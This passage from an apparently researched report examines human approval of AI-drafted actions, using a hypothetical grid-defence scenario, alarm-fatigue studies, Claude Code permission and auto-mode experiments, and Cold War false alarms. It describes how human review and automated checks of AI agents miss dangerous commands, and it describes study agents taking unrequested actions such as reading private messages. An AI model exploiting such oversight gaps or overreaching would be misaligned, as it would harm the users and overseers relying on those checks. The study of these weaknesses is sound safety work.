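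Plain-English explanations brought no overall improvement. Some described the rule too loosely, leaving out one of its conditions. People were less accurate with these than with exact explanations, and more confident than with no explanation. A line such as "checked: grid remains stable" on the operator's screen would have the same weakness, because it is looser than what the verifier tested.

Ten programmers thought aloud while they judged such rules. When they decided that a rule was wrong, they had usually worked through a case in which it would fail, and most did this to confirm a suspicion they already had. A better screen could supply the case before any suspicion arises, for instance by showing the run that came closest to breaking a requirement. Siu and colleagues similarly propose showing example runs next to a specification.

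### Two defensive changes that caused outages

Engineers' own protective changes have gone wrong in the ways described above. Neither of the two outages below involved AI drafting, but a defence caused the damage in both.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its software on Windows computers, and the computers that loaded them crashed. The update crippled millions of devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a type of rule for spotting new attack techniques. That rule type's definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the software on the computers supplied only 20.

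For months this did no harm. The tests and the first few releases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the software never tried to read one. One of the July rules required a specific value there. CrowdStrike's validator, the program that checks rules before release, passed the rule because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. When the rule ran, the software tried to read a value that wasn't there, which crashed Windows.

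Three of the four weaknesses of a pass appear in this case, and only a wrong requirement is absent. The validator had a logic error, which came from a false assumption, and the tests covered too narrow a range to expose the error. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the rules because of a stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier releases. These were real reasons for confidence, but none of them concerned the 21st field.

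CrowdStrike describes the change as part of regular operations, so calling it an emergency measure would be an exaggeration. But the company uses these rules to respond to threats quickly, and at that time the rules skipped the staged release that its main software went through. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but the effects lasted much longer. Ten days after the update, about 99% of its Windows installations were online again.

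Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, was under more pressure on 5 December 2025. That week researchers had disclosed a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, and the company was changing its firewall to protect customers. Cloudflare (2025) describes two changes. The first raised the size of request the firewall could examine from 128 KB to 1 MB, and went out gradually. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a second change.

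The company used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule, through a system that reaches every server within seconds. It had used the killswitch successfully before and followed its standard procedure, but had never applied it to a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The killswitch skipped the rule correctly. Older code then tried to read the skipped rule's results, which didn't exist, and returned an error because of a bug that had been there for years.

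The change went out at 08:47 UTC and took full effect a minute later. The outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and reversing the change ended the outage at 09:12, after about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports killswitches and argues that operators are better prepared for the unexpected when they have more ways to alter a running system. But people rarely use such controls, so some combinations are first tried in an emergency.

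An approver with eight minutes would have found little wrong with either change, because the faults were in the surrounding systems. One change set a value in a field, and the other switched off a tool that no customer used. The approver would have done better to ask whether anyone had made exactly that change before. In both cases, no one had. A program can often check this from records, but most first-time changes do no harm, so an approver can use the result only to decide where to look.

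Both companies responded with plans to release such changes in stages, and Cloudflare (2025) named its programme "Code Orange: Fail Small". A staged release tests a change on the real system while putting only a small group of machines at risk. It would probably have limited both outages, because the faults appeared soon after the changes arrived. Staging is much less useful for the operator's filter rule. The utility could try the rule at one substation for two minutes, see nothing unusual and still lose the factory signal in January. Staging also takes time, and the malware keeps spreading everywhere else during those two minutes.

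### A verifier panel for the night operator

The panel below would sit beside the approver's brief. It is invented, like the rest of the example, and nobody has tested it. Its first three lines follow Keles's division between what a proof establishes, what it assumes and what it leaves open.

| | A: block type-12 messages | B: isolate 14 substations |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | Proof: blocks every type-12 message and no others. Test: 90 days of recorded traffic. | Simulation: 400 grid states with normal supply. No line overloaded, no hospital without power. |
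| Assumed | Malware spreads only by type-12 messages (drafter). Nothing else needs them (drafter). | Local settings match the March records (utility). |
| Not checked | Supply shortage. Restart after a blackout. | Supply shortage. A line failing during the isolation. |
| Worst case found | No other message lost. | One line at 94% of its limit, on a cold evening. |
| Undoing it | Tested: 4 seconds. | Reconnection not simulated. |

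A green tick would look the same for both actions, although the evidence behind them is quite different. The filter has a proof, but it shows only that the rule blocks what the drafter told it to block. The isolation plan has no proof. It was simulated 400 times, and the worst run used nearly all of one line's capacity, a figure the operator can compare with tonight's weather. Worse cases could still happen, so the screen should describe this one as the worst case "found".

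The word in brackets after each assumption is its source. If the verifier built its checks on an assumption the drafter supplied, the pass gives no independent support for that assumption. Here both assumptions behind the filter came from the drafter, so an operator with time for one phone call should probably use it to check them.

The utility could keep a standing list of conditions that matter on any grid, such as shortages, storms, maintenance work and restarts, and the verifier could print the ones it did not check. The list would miss conditions nobody had thought of, but "supply shortage" would appear on the panel even if nobody involved remembered the factory signal. The operator could ask an engineer what control messages the grid sends in a shortage, or order a simulation if it takes under a minute. The simulation would help only if its model includes control messages as well as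 power flows.

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew in general terms that their checks were incomplete, but still missed most of the silent defects. This is a reason to name the specific gaps instead of including the usual warning that checks don't cover everything. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could highlight untested requirements, but they didn't test this. Approvers may also pay less attention to specific gaps if the same four appear every night.

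The panel takes about half a minute to read, while a tick takes no time. After the brief, the first judgement and the panel, the operator has around six and a half minutes left. If the operator never acts on what the panel shows, the tick is the better design, and the utility would have to measure both to find out.

### Approving the specification in advance

The programmers who judged AI-written rules spent about two minutes on each one. A utility could spend months reviewing and approving a specification before any emergency, then let a machine check each plan against it. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes the general case for software, and would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. Kleppmann isn't worried about systems that invent nonsense, because the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make them try again.

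In *Updates*, a developer writing as gasstationmanager (2026) describes a registry of AI-written mathematical proofs that already divides the work this way. Programs check the proofs, and human experts sign off on the statements the proofs are supposed to establish.

For the grid, this would mean agreeing beforehand on requirements, the kinds of action a drafter may take and how much load each line may carry. The engineers could ask the factories which signals they depend on. They could also test the specification on past incidents and plant faulty versions to see whether reviewers notice. None of this could be done in eight minutes, but during the attack any plan that met the specification could run immediately.

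Time alone doesn't guarantee a good specification. CrowdStrike defined its new rule type through its normal development process, and the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 then lasted almost five months. Some decisions are also hard to write down as rules. Keles argues that the closer software comes to its users, the harder it is to define what makes it correct. A rule for which district should lose power first is probably hard to define for the same reason, even though every engineer involved could agree on a line's load limit.

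The main objection is that a novel threat may be unlike anything people imagined when they wrote the specification. The specification may then be too strict and forbid the response that the emergency requires. For example, the only way to stop the malware may be to cut a line that feeds a hospital, and the hospital has generators. The verifier rejects the plan, but a person can see the rejection and decide whether to make an exception. The specification may instead be too loose and allow a plan that causes harm nobody thought to forbid. That plan passes and runs, and no one finds out until the factories fail to disconnect.

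Review during the emergency is a weak defence against a loose specification, given how often people missed silent defects even when they were looking at the code. It still has some value, because the approver may know something about that night that the people who wrote the specification could not have known months earlier. Assumptions about the attack itself, such as that the malware spreads only through type-12 messages, can't be settled in advance.

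So the utility could settle the requirements beforehand and leave the assumptions to be checked on the night of the incident. Plans made entirely of easily reversible steps could run as soon as they passed verification. For other plans, the screen would show two or three named assumptions, and the operator would check whether they hold at that moment. The operator can find out by telephone, for example, whether a repair crew is on the line or whether a maintenance laptop has been connected since midnight. The operator would no longer have to redo the simulation or judge whether "no overloaded lines" is the right rule.

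## Deployed systems: alarm fatigue and repeated approval requests

If a utility lets verified, easily reversible plans run without human approval, its operators also get fewer requests, which should reduce alarm fatigue. Much of the research on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors and prescribing software interrupt staff all day.

### How alarm fatigue develops

A bedside monitor sounds when a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit. A loose sensor can cause a false alarm. A nuisance alarm is accurate but needs no response, as when a patient's oxygen dips but recovers within seconds. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) counts both as nonactionable and reports that 1% to 36% of alarms needed attention or treatment, depending on the hospital setting. A more recent review, *Improving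 the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026), cites earlier studies in which 72% to 99% of alarms were nonactionable. In the unit described in *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, each occupied bed produced a new monitor alarm about every 88 seconds, and staff acted on 5% of them.

A nurse who hurried to every alarm in that unit would make 19 unnecessary trips for each useful one, so it is reasonable to start discounting them. But Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, describe how frequent false alarms gradually wear down people's confidence until they disregard a genuine one, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Some staff turn the volume down or switch alarms off.

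There is limited evidence that heavy alarm loads slow people down. Most of the measurements Michels and colleagues found were questionnaires in which staff rated their own fatigue. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* includes only two studies that compared alarm load with response time. On one adult ward, nurses took about 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but exposure to false alarms in particular made no clear difference. In a children's ward and intensive care unit, nurses responded more slowly as the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours rose, so this kind of fatigue can build up within a single shift.

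Heavy loads also affect some alarms more than others. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. Staff typically confirmed a severe alarm, such as one for a stopped heart, in 11 seconds and a milder one in 132 seconds. A one-second delay in confirming severe alarms was associated with an extra 128 alarms an hour, while the same delay for mild alarms was associated with only about five. Confirming an alarm only means pressing a button, so these times don't show whether anyone gave the right treatment. But they suggest that busy staff neglect the least urgent-looking alarms first. A utility could therefore give novel countermeasures a signal that nothing else in the control room uses.

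Asking less often also has a drawback. In a randomised trial covered by the 2016 review, lowering the oxygen alarm threshold from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61% but raised the incidence of genuinely low oxygen lasting more than a minute from 2% to 6%.

### Drug alerts and correct overrides

A tired nurse leaves an alarm unanswered, but a tired approver is more likely to click "approve", because that makes the request go away. Alerts in prescribing software are more like approval requests in this respect. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another the patient takes, a warning box appears, and the doctor can usually dismiss it with a click.

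Doctors and other prescribers override most drug-interaction alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Many of these overrides are correct. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may already have booked the blood test that would reveal a problem. Across the studies in the review, the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so in some settings clinicians were rightly dismissing alerts that wasted their time, while in others they were ignoring warnings they should have heeded. The override rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

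Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of such alerts and found only one that defined how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. They show why a definition matters with a study in which drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. If fatigue were the cause, clinicians would probably override all types of alert at about the same rate. They may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were, in which case they need clearer warnings, and cutting the number of alerts could do harm.

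Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level. A utility would therefore need to measure how well operators judge plans when the AI drafter is new. Without that baseline, it could not interpret a 95% approval rate three years later.

People can start overriding alerts out of habit even where most overrides are correct. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can make overriding automatic. People develop this habit by repeatedly overriding alerts that are in fact false.

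### Why users approve commands and reject plans

Programmers who use AI coding agents face the same problem. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems, 15 of which ask people to approve actions while the agent works. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single task such as reorganising a program's login code can trigger dozens of requests.

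In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, each of which asks about one action, such as running a command. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. As of June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

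The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because they could be rejecting exactly the 3% of commands that are bad. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve them without reading.

Anthropic doesn't explain why users resist plans more than commands, but several differences probably contribute. Plans arrive less often, are written in ordinary language, and come before the work starts, when changes are easy to make. Perhaps most importantly, users know what they asked for, and a plan can differ from it in many harmless ways. For example, a user who wanted a small repair may reject a sound proposal to rewrite the whole file.

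Users can reject plans in this way without looking for hidden faults. Suppose one plan in twenty is bad, and a user rejects 40% of the good plans but only 20% of the bad ones. That user would reject 39% of plans overall, the same as Claude Code's users, yet would screen plans worse than someone who approves everything. The published figure doesn't separate good plans from bad, so a careful reader could have the same rejection rate as this user.

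Two of the likely reasons for the encouraging 39% don't apply in the emergency, even though the night operator will be approving a plan. The operator had no particular filter rule in mind to compare the draft with, and sending it back for revision takes time while the malware spreads.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To find out how often people catch a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor run a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

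The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), the catch rate used for the weak reviewer in the earlier arithmetic. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode did equally well throughout.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with alarm fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's position in the session was randomized, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or seen no reason to protect a machine that wasn't theirs.

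The results also show roughly how much human review would add to the automated check. People caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, and 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%. So they did worse on the commands that the check also missed, as the theory of shared errors would predict. Adding their six catches raises the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. With so few cases, the true value of the 5% figure could plausibly be anything from about 2% to 11%.

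Several things limit how far these results apply to emergencies. Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits commercially when customers let agents run longer without interruption. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Each tester judged a single bad command with no emergency under way. Their task was easier than the night operator's in that the danger was visible in the text, while nothing in the filter rule shows the loss of the factory signal. It was also harder, because the command came in the middle of other work and looked like all the prompts before it.

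The experiment also gives no false rejection rate for the automated check, so the 89% figure alone doesn't show that the check makes better decisions.

Anthropic's data from real use also support the experiment's finding, though less firmly. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's results the next day, agreed that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's related tests of resistance to malicious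 instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Even so, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (systems in live use). Cutting fourteen substations off from a control network is such a change. The advice may be sound, since a person reviewing one important change has more reason to read it than a tester on prompt 51. But the experiment didn't test that kind of review.

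### Rules that people write for themselves

Users can also avoid repeated requests by deciding their answers beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and some purchases. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

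One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. People in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | AI model screened first | Wrote own rules |
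|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This left them to decide during the day, when they usually said yes. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. "Never" would have been an ideal rule for private information, since none of the required actions touched it, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. People also approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take.

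The difference between people who wrote rules and those who reviewed every action remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between rule-writers and the AI-screened group did not. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the original randomised sample gave a similar result. It is less clear why rule-writers approved a much larger share of the actions they saw. They saw only actions covered by their own "ask" rules, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether writing rules makes people more lenient. Participants in all three groups felt firmly in control, so an approver's sense of control doesn't show how much they are blocking.

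A utility that approves its specification in advance could make the same mistake. Engineers who can't agree on whether a drafter may ever cut power to a hospital could easily compromise by writing "ask the operator". The specification would then look complete, but the hardest decisions would still be left to someone with eight minutes to make them. Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions they would be asked to approve and how often. For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which is a form of management by exception.

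In the AI-screened group, the model flagged every unrequested action, but people then approved nearly half of them. An automated check's accuracy has its full effect only when the check blocks bad actions itself, as auto mode usually does, because once it refers an action to a person, the result depends on that person's answer.

Yan's participants were still much better approvers than Anthropic's testers. Those asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and only about 6% of the required ones, a ratio of around ten. The two tasks differ in many ways, including Yan's use of plain-language descriptions, the severity of the bad actions, and how common the bad requests were. Seven of Yan's 18 requests should have been refused, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session.

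### When bad requests are rare

People are more likely to miss something that seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say that something is there.

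The low-prevalence effect differs from alarm fatigue, although the two often occur together. Fatigue depends on how many requests a person has handled, and rest should help. The low-prevalence effect depends on the share of those requests that were bad, so even a well-rested approver can show it. A better drafter or verifier should make the effect stronger, because bad requests become rarer.

Neither problem probably affects an approver who gets one real request in several years. Such an approver hasn't had enough requests to grow tired of them, or to learn how often novel countermeasures are bad. Instead, they lack practice. They may never have seen a bad plan, or found out afterwards whether a plan they approved was sound. Bainbridge's point about fading skills applies fully here.

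Suppose, for illustration, that a utility needs a novel countermeasure once every three years and that twelve operators share the shifts equally. Each operator would face one such request every 36 years on average, and most would retire without handling a second. If one draft in twenty is bad, the utility would see a bad one about every 60 years. Real emergencies would be too rare to show how often operators catch bad drafts, so the utility would have to rely on drills with planted faults.

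A central team that handled approvals for 150 such utilities could get more practice, since it would see about one request a week and two or three bad plans a year. Its members would learn what a normal plan looks like, but because 95% of the plans would be good, the low-prevalence effect could become their main problem. They would also know less about each grid than the local operator, who might remember the factory signal or the repair crew when someone 500 kilometres away probably wouldn't.

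| Who approves | Requests | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who also approves routine changes | Dozens per shift, nearly all good | Alarm fatigue and the low-prevalence effect |
| Operator who gets requests only in emergencies | One in many years | Lack of practice |
| Central team for many utilities | About one a week, nearly all good | Low-prevalence effect and little local knowledge |
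| Senior manager on call at home | One in many years | Lack of practice, and minutes lost to waking up and logging in |

Sending users fewer approval requests reduces fatigue but also gives them less practice at deciding. Coding agents are already moving toward fewer requests. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on its individual and team plans, so many users will see far fewer prompts. Claude Code returns to manual approval when its automated check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users then have to judge the agent's actions just when they look most doubtful, and with less recent practice.

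For the utility, the operator who approves routine changes all night is probably the worst choice to approve the isolation plan. Routine requests are frequent enough to build a habit of approving but mostly too simple to be useful practice, and the isolation plan looks much like them. The utility would do better to let the verifier handle routine changes alone, keep human approval for novel countermeasures, and run regular drills to replace the lost practice.

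A central team with a low average workload can still be overwhelmed when many requests arrive at once. An attack that spreads through a common type of controller could reach forty utilities on the same night. A team that normally gets one request a week would then get forty, each with its own approval window of a few minutes. Adding people helps only if each request has a named owner. In Johansson and colleagues' interviews, a doctor described alarms that nobody answered while the nurse was away, because everyone else thought they were somebody else's problem.

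An operator who gets requests only in emergencies can still become fatigued. If the malware keeps changing and the drafter revises its plan every five minutes, the operator will answer 24 requests in two hours, on top of the control room's ordinary alarms. Two hours of nonactionable alarms was enough to slow the nurses on the children's units. The drafter could reduce the load by asking again only when a revision adds a new kind of action. A second operator could also take over after the first hour, but a handover takes several minutes, which the approval window may not allow.

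## Case reports: warnings and responses judged in seconds or minutes

Military officers, missile crews and pilots have sometimes had to judge a machine's output in less than the night operator's eight minutes. Most of the people in the cases below had to decide whether a warning was true, which is only the first of the operator's five questions. None had to approve a new plan generated by a machine.

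### One radar and a missile off Oregon

By 1979 the United States had two independent ways of detecting a missile attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes satellites that picked up the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars that tracked the missile itself. Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. The three posts also received some satellite and radar data directly, so their duty officers could compare it with NORAD's results.

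In the eighteen months to June 1980, the posts held about 3,850 conference calls over such data, or seven a day. Of these, 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. Four alarms led to the next level of call, a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers and starts measures to protect the forces.

One of the four began at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call. Odom told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call, but the officer did not, because no second radar confirmed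 the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

As NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system, Odom wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also given a high-confidence track, which was accurate, but the object was space debris. A radar can correctly detect an object without showing that it is a missile. Likewise, a verifier can correctly pass a plan without showing that the plan is safe.

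### A test attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, part of a test scenario got into NORAD's live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes a display that looked like a full-scale Soviet attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Its pattern gave the officers no reason for doubt, because the scenario was designed to be realistic.

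Separate sensors gave officers a reason to doubt the warning. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passes on the explanation that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, gave Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none, and the satellites showed no launches. According to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within sixty seconds, and the conference judged the warning false in under six minutes.

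Before then, NORAD had sent up ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

Accounts differ on how quickly NORAD recognised the error. Its officers told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. But a later National Security Archive summary states that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, wrote that it was impossible to work out from Brown's account what had happened, according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a volume of official papers. Brown, the defence secretary, gave the six-minute figure in a document meant to reassure the president, and it may be too flattering.

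Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, told a more alarming story in his memoirs. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was convinced that the United States had to strike back, but had decided to wait for confirmation before ringing Carter. A minute before Brzezinski meant to make that call, Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand, and its date is uncertain. The National Security Archive places it in November 1979, while *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified documents, connects the 3 a.m. call with an alarm seven months later.

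### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

That alarm lasted much longer, although the evidence against it was stronger. The times below come from the same reconstruction, which reconciles several official accounts.

| Time on 3 June 1980 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
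| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
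| 2:54 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

Officers told the Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater list the officers' three reasons: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. The officers reached this conclusion without knowing the cause. Investigators later traced the numbers to a 46-cent chip that was putting twos in place of zeros in a message NORAD sent constantly to test its lines. In July, Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

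It is hard to see why the alarm went on for half an hour if everyone doubted the display so soon. Hart and Goldwater accept the explanation that the duty officer called the higher conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds this far too generous, because that conference set off further protective measures, including the take-off at 2:51. It argues that the officers followed their checklists over the sensor data, and that a checklist option to distrust the display without knowing why it was wrong might have helped. The "Can't judge" button in the night operator's brief would serve a similar purpose.

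NORAD could say that its sensors had detected nothing, but it could not explain what was on the other screens because it had no display of the messages its own computer was sending. The reconstruction includes a thought experiment in which an AI-generated assessment replaces the numbers. A call to a higher command post might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the assessment was produced. The night operator would have the same problem when calling the utility's headquarters about a plan that headquarters had not drafted either.

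The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. This time NORAD formally denied an attack after about three and a half minutes, and the duty officers did not call a threat assessment conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms. But Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, and its alert lasted 17 minutes. Knowing that a system is unreliable does little good if the procedure still requires people to act on it. Strategic Air Command later required the duty officer, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct signals before alerting the crews.

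Hart and Goldwater defended the alerts as prudent, since bombers had only a few minutes to escape a real attack and could easily switch their engines off. That is a good argument for taking a reversible step quickly by default. But the Soviet Union might not have seen this step as reversible. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw the American alert might raise their own and start a chain reaction. An official would not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

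Official assessments of the danger also differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country was in no way close to starting a nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, blamed the June alarms partly on insufficient checks on outgoing messages. Four years later, GAO testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both assessments could be right, because starting bomber engines on false data is a premature reaction but still many steps from an attack.

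The senators also worried that if an enemy fed stray data into the system before a real attack, officers might waste vital minutes looking for a fault. An officer who has learned to dismiss odd readings is less likely to act on a false alarm but easier to deceive in this way.

### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, looked for visual confirmation of the launches and told the next command post that the alarm was false (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

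Petrov later gave his reasons, which Physics Today summarises. His main reason was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. However, the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because real missiles would not have come within range until minutes later.

Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning was that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. That reasoning depended on how the system happened to fail. If the fault had produced 1,400 missiles, as the test scenario did in Colorado, the number would have looked like an attack. The same reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack by an unusual enemy who began with only five.

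According to Podvig, Soviet leaders had no practice of launching missiles on a warning alone. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a preliminary command. After sending it, the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Officers at higher command posts would also have assessed Petrov's alarm. The popular account, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war, assumes that the leaders would have launched on the warning alone.

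Podvig's version is more convincing about the procedure, although the evidence for it is thin. Podvig says documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, which came during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. His judgement was correct in either version, but in Podvig's it was one assessment among several rather than the final decision.

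A night operator could look for the same grounds for doubt. The closest thing to a separate sensor would be a technician at a substation who can see whether a controller is behaving strangely. The operator might learn about the system's weaknesses from a list of the drafter's past false alarms. An implausible pattern of attack would be harder to recognise, because malware has no standard plan.

### Two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down

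On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed it heading straight for them.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They had few ways to check the classification. They sent the radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. The board concluded that a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment had contributed to the accident. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The lack of any warning from the satellites had given the officers at NORAD a reason to doubt an attack,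 whereas the lack of a reply from the Tornado seemed to confirm one, although a broken transmitter would also have explained it.

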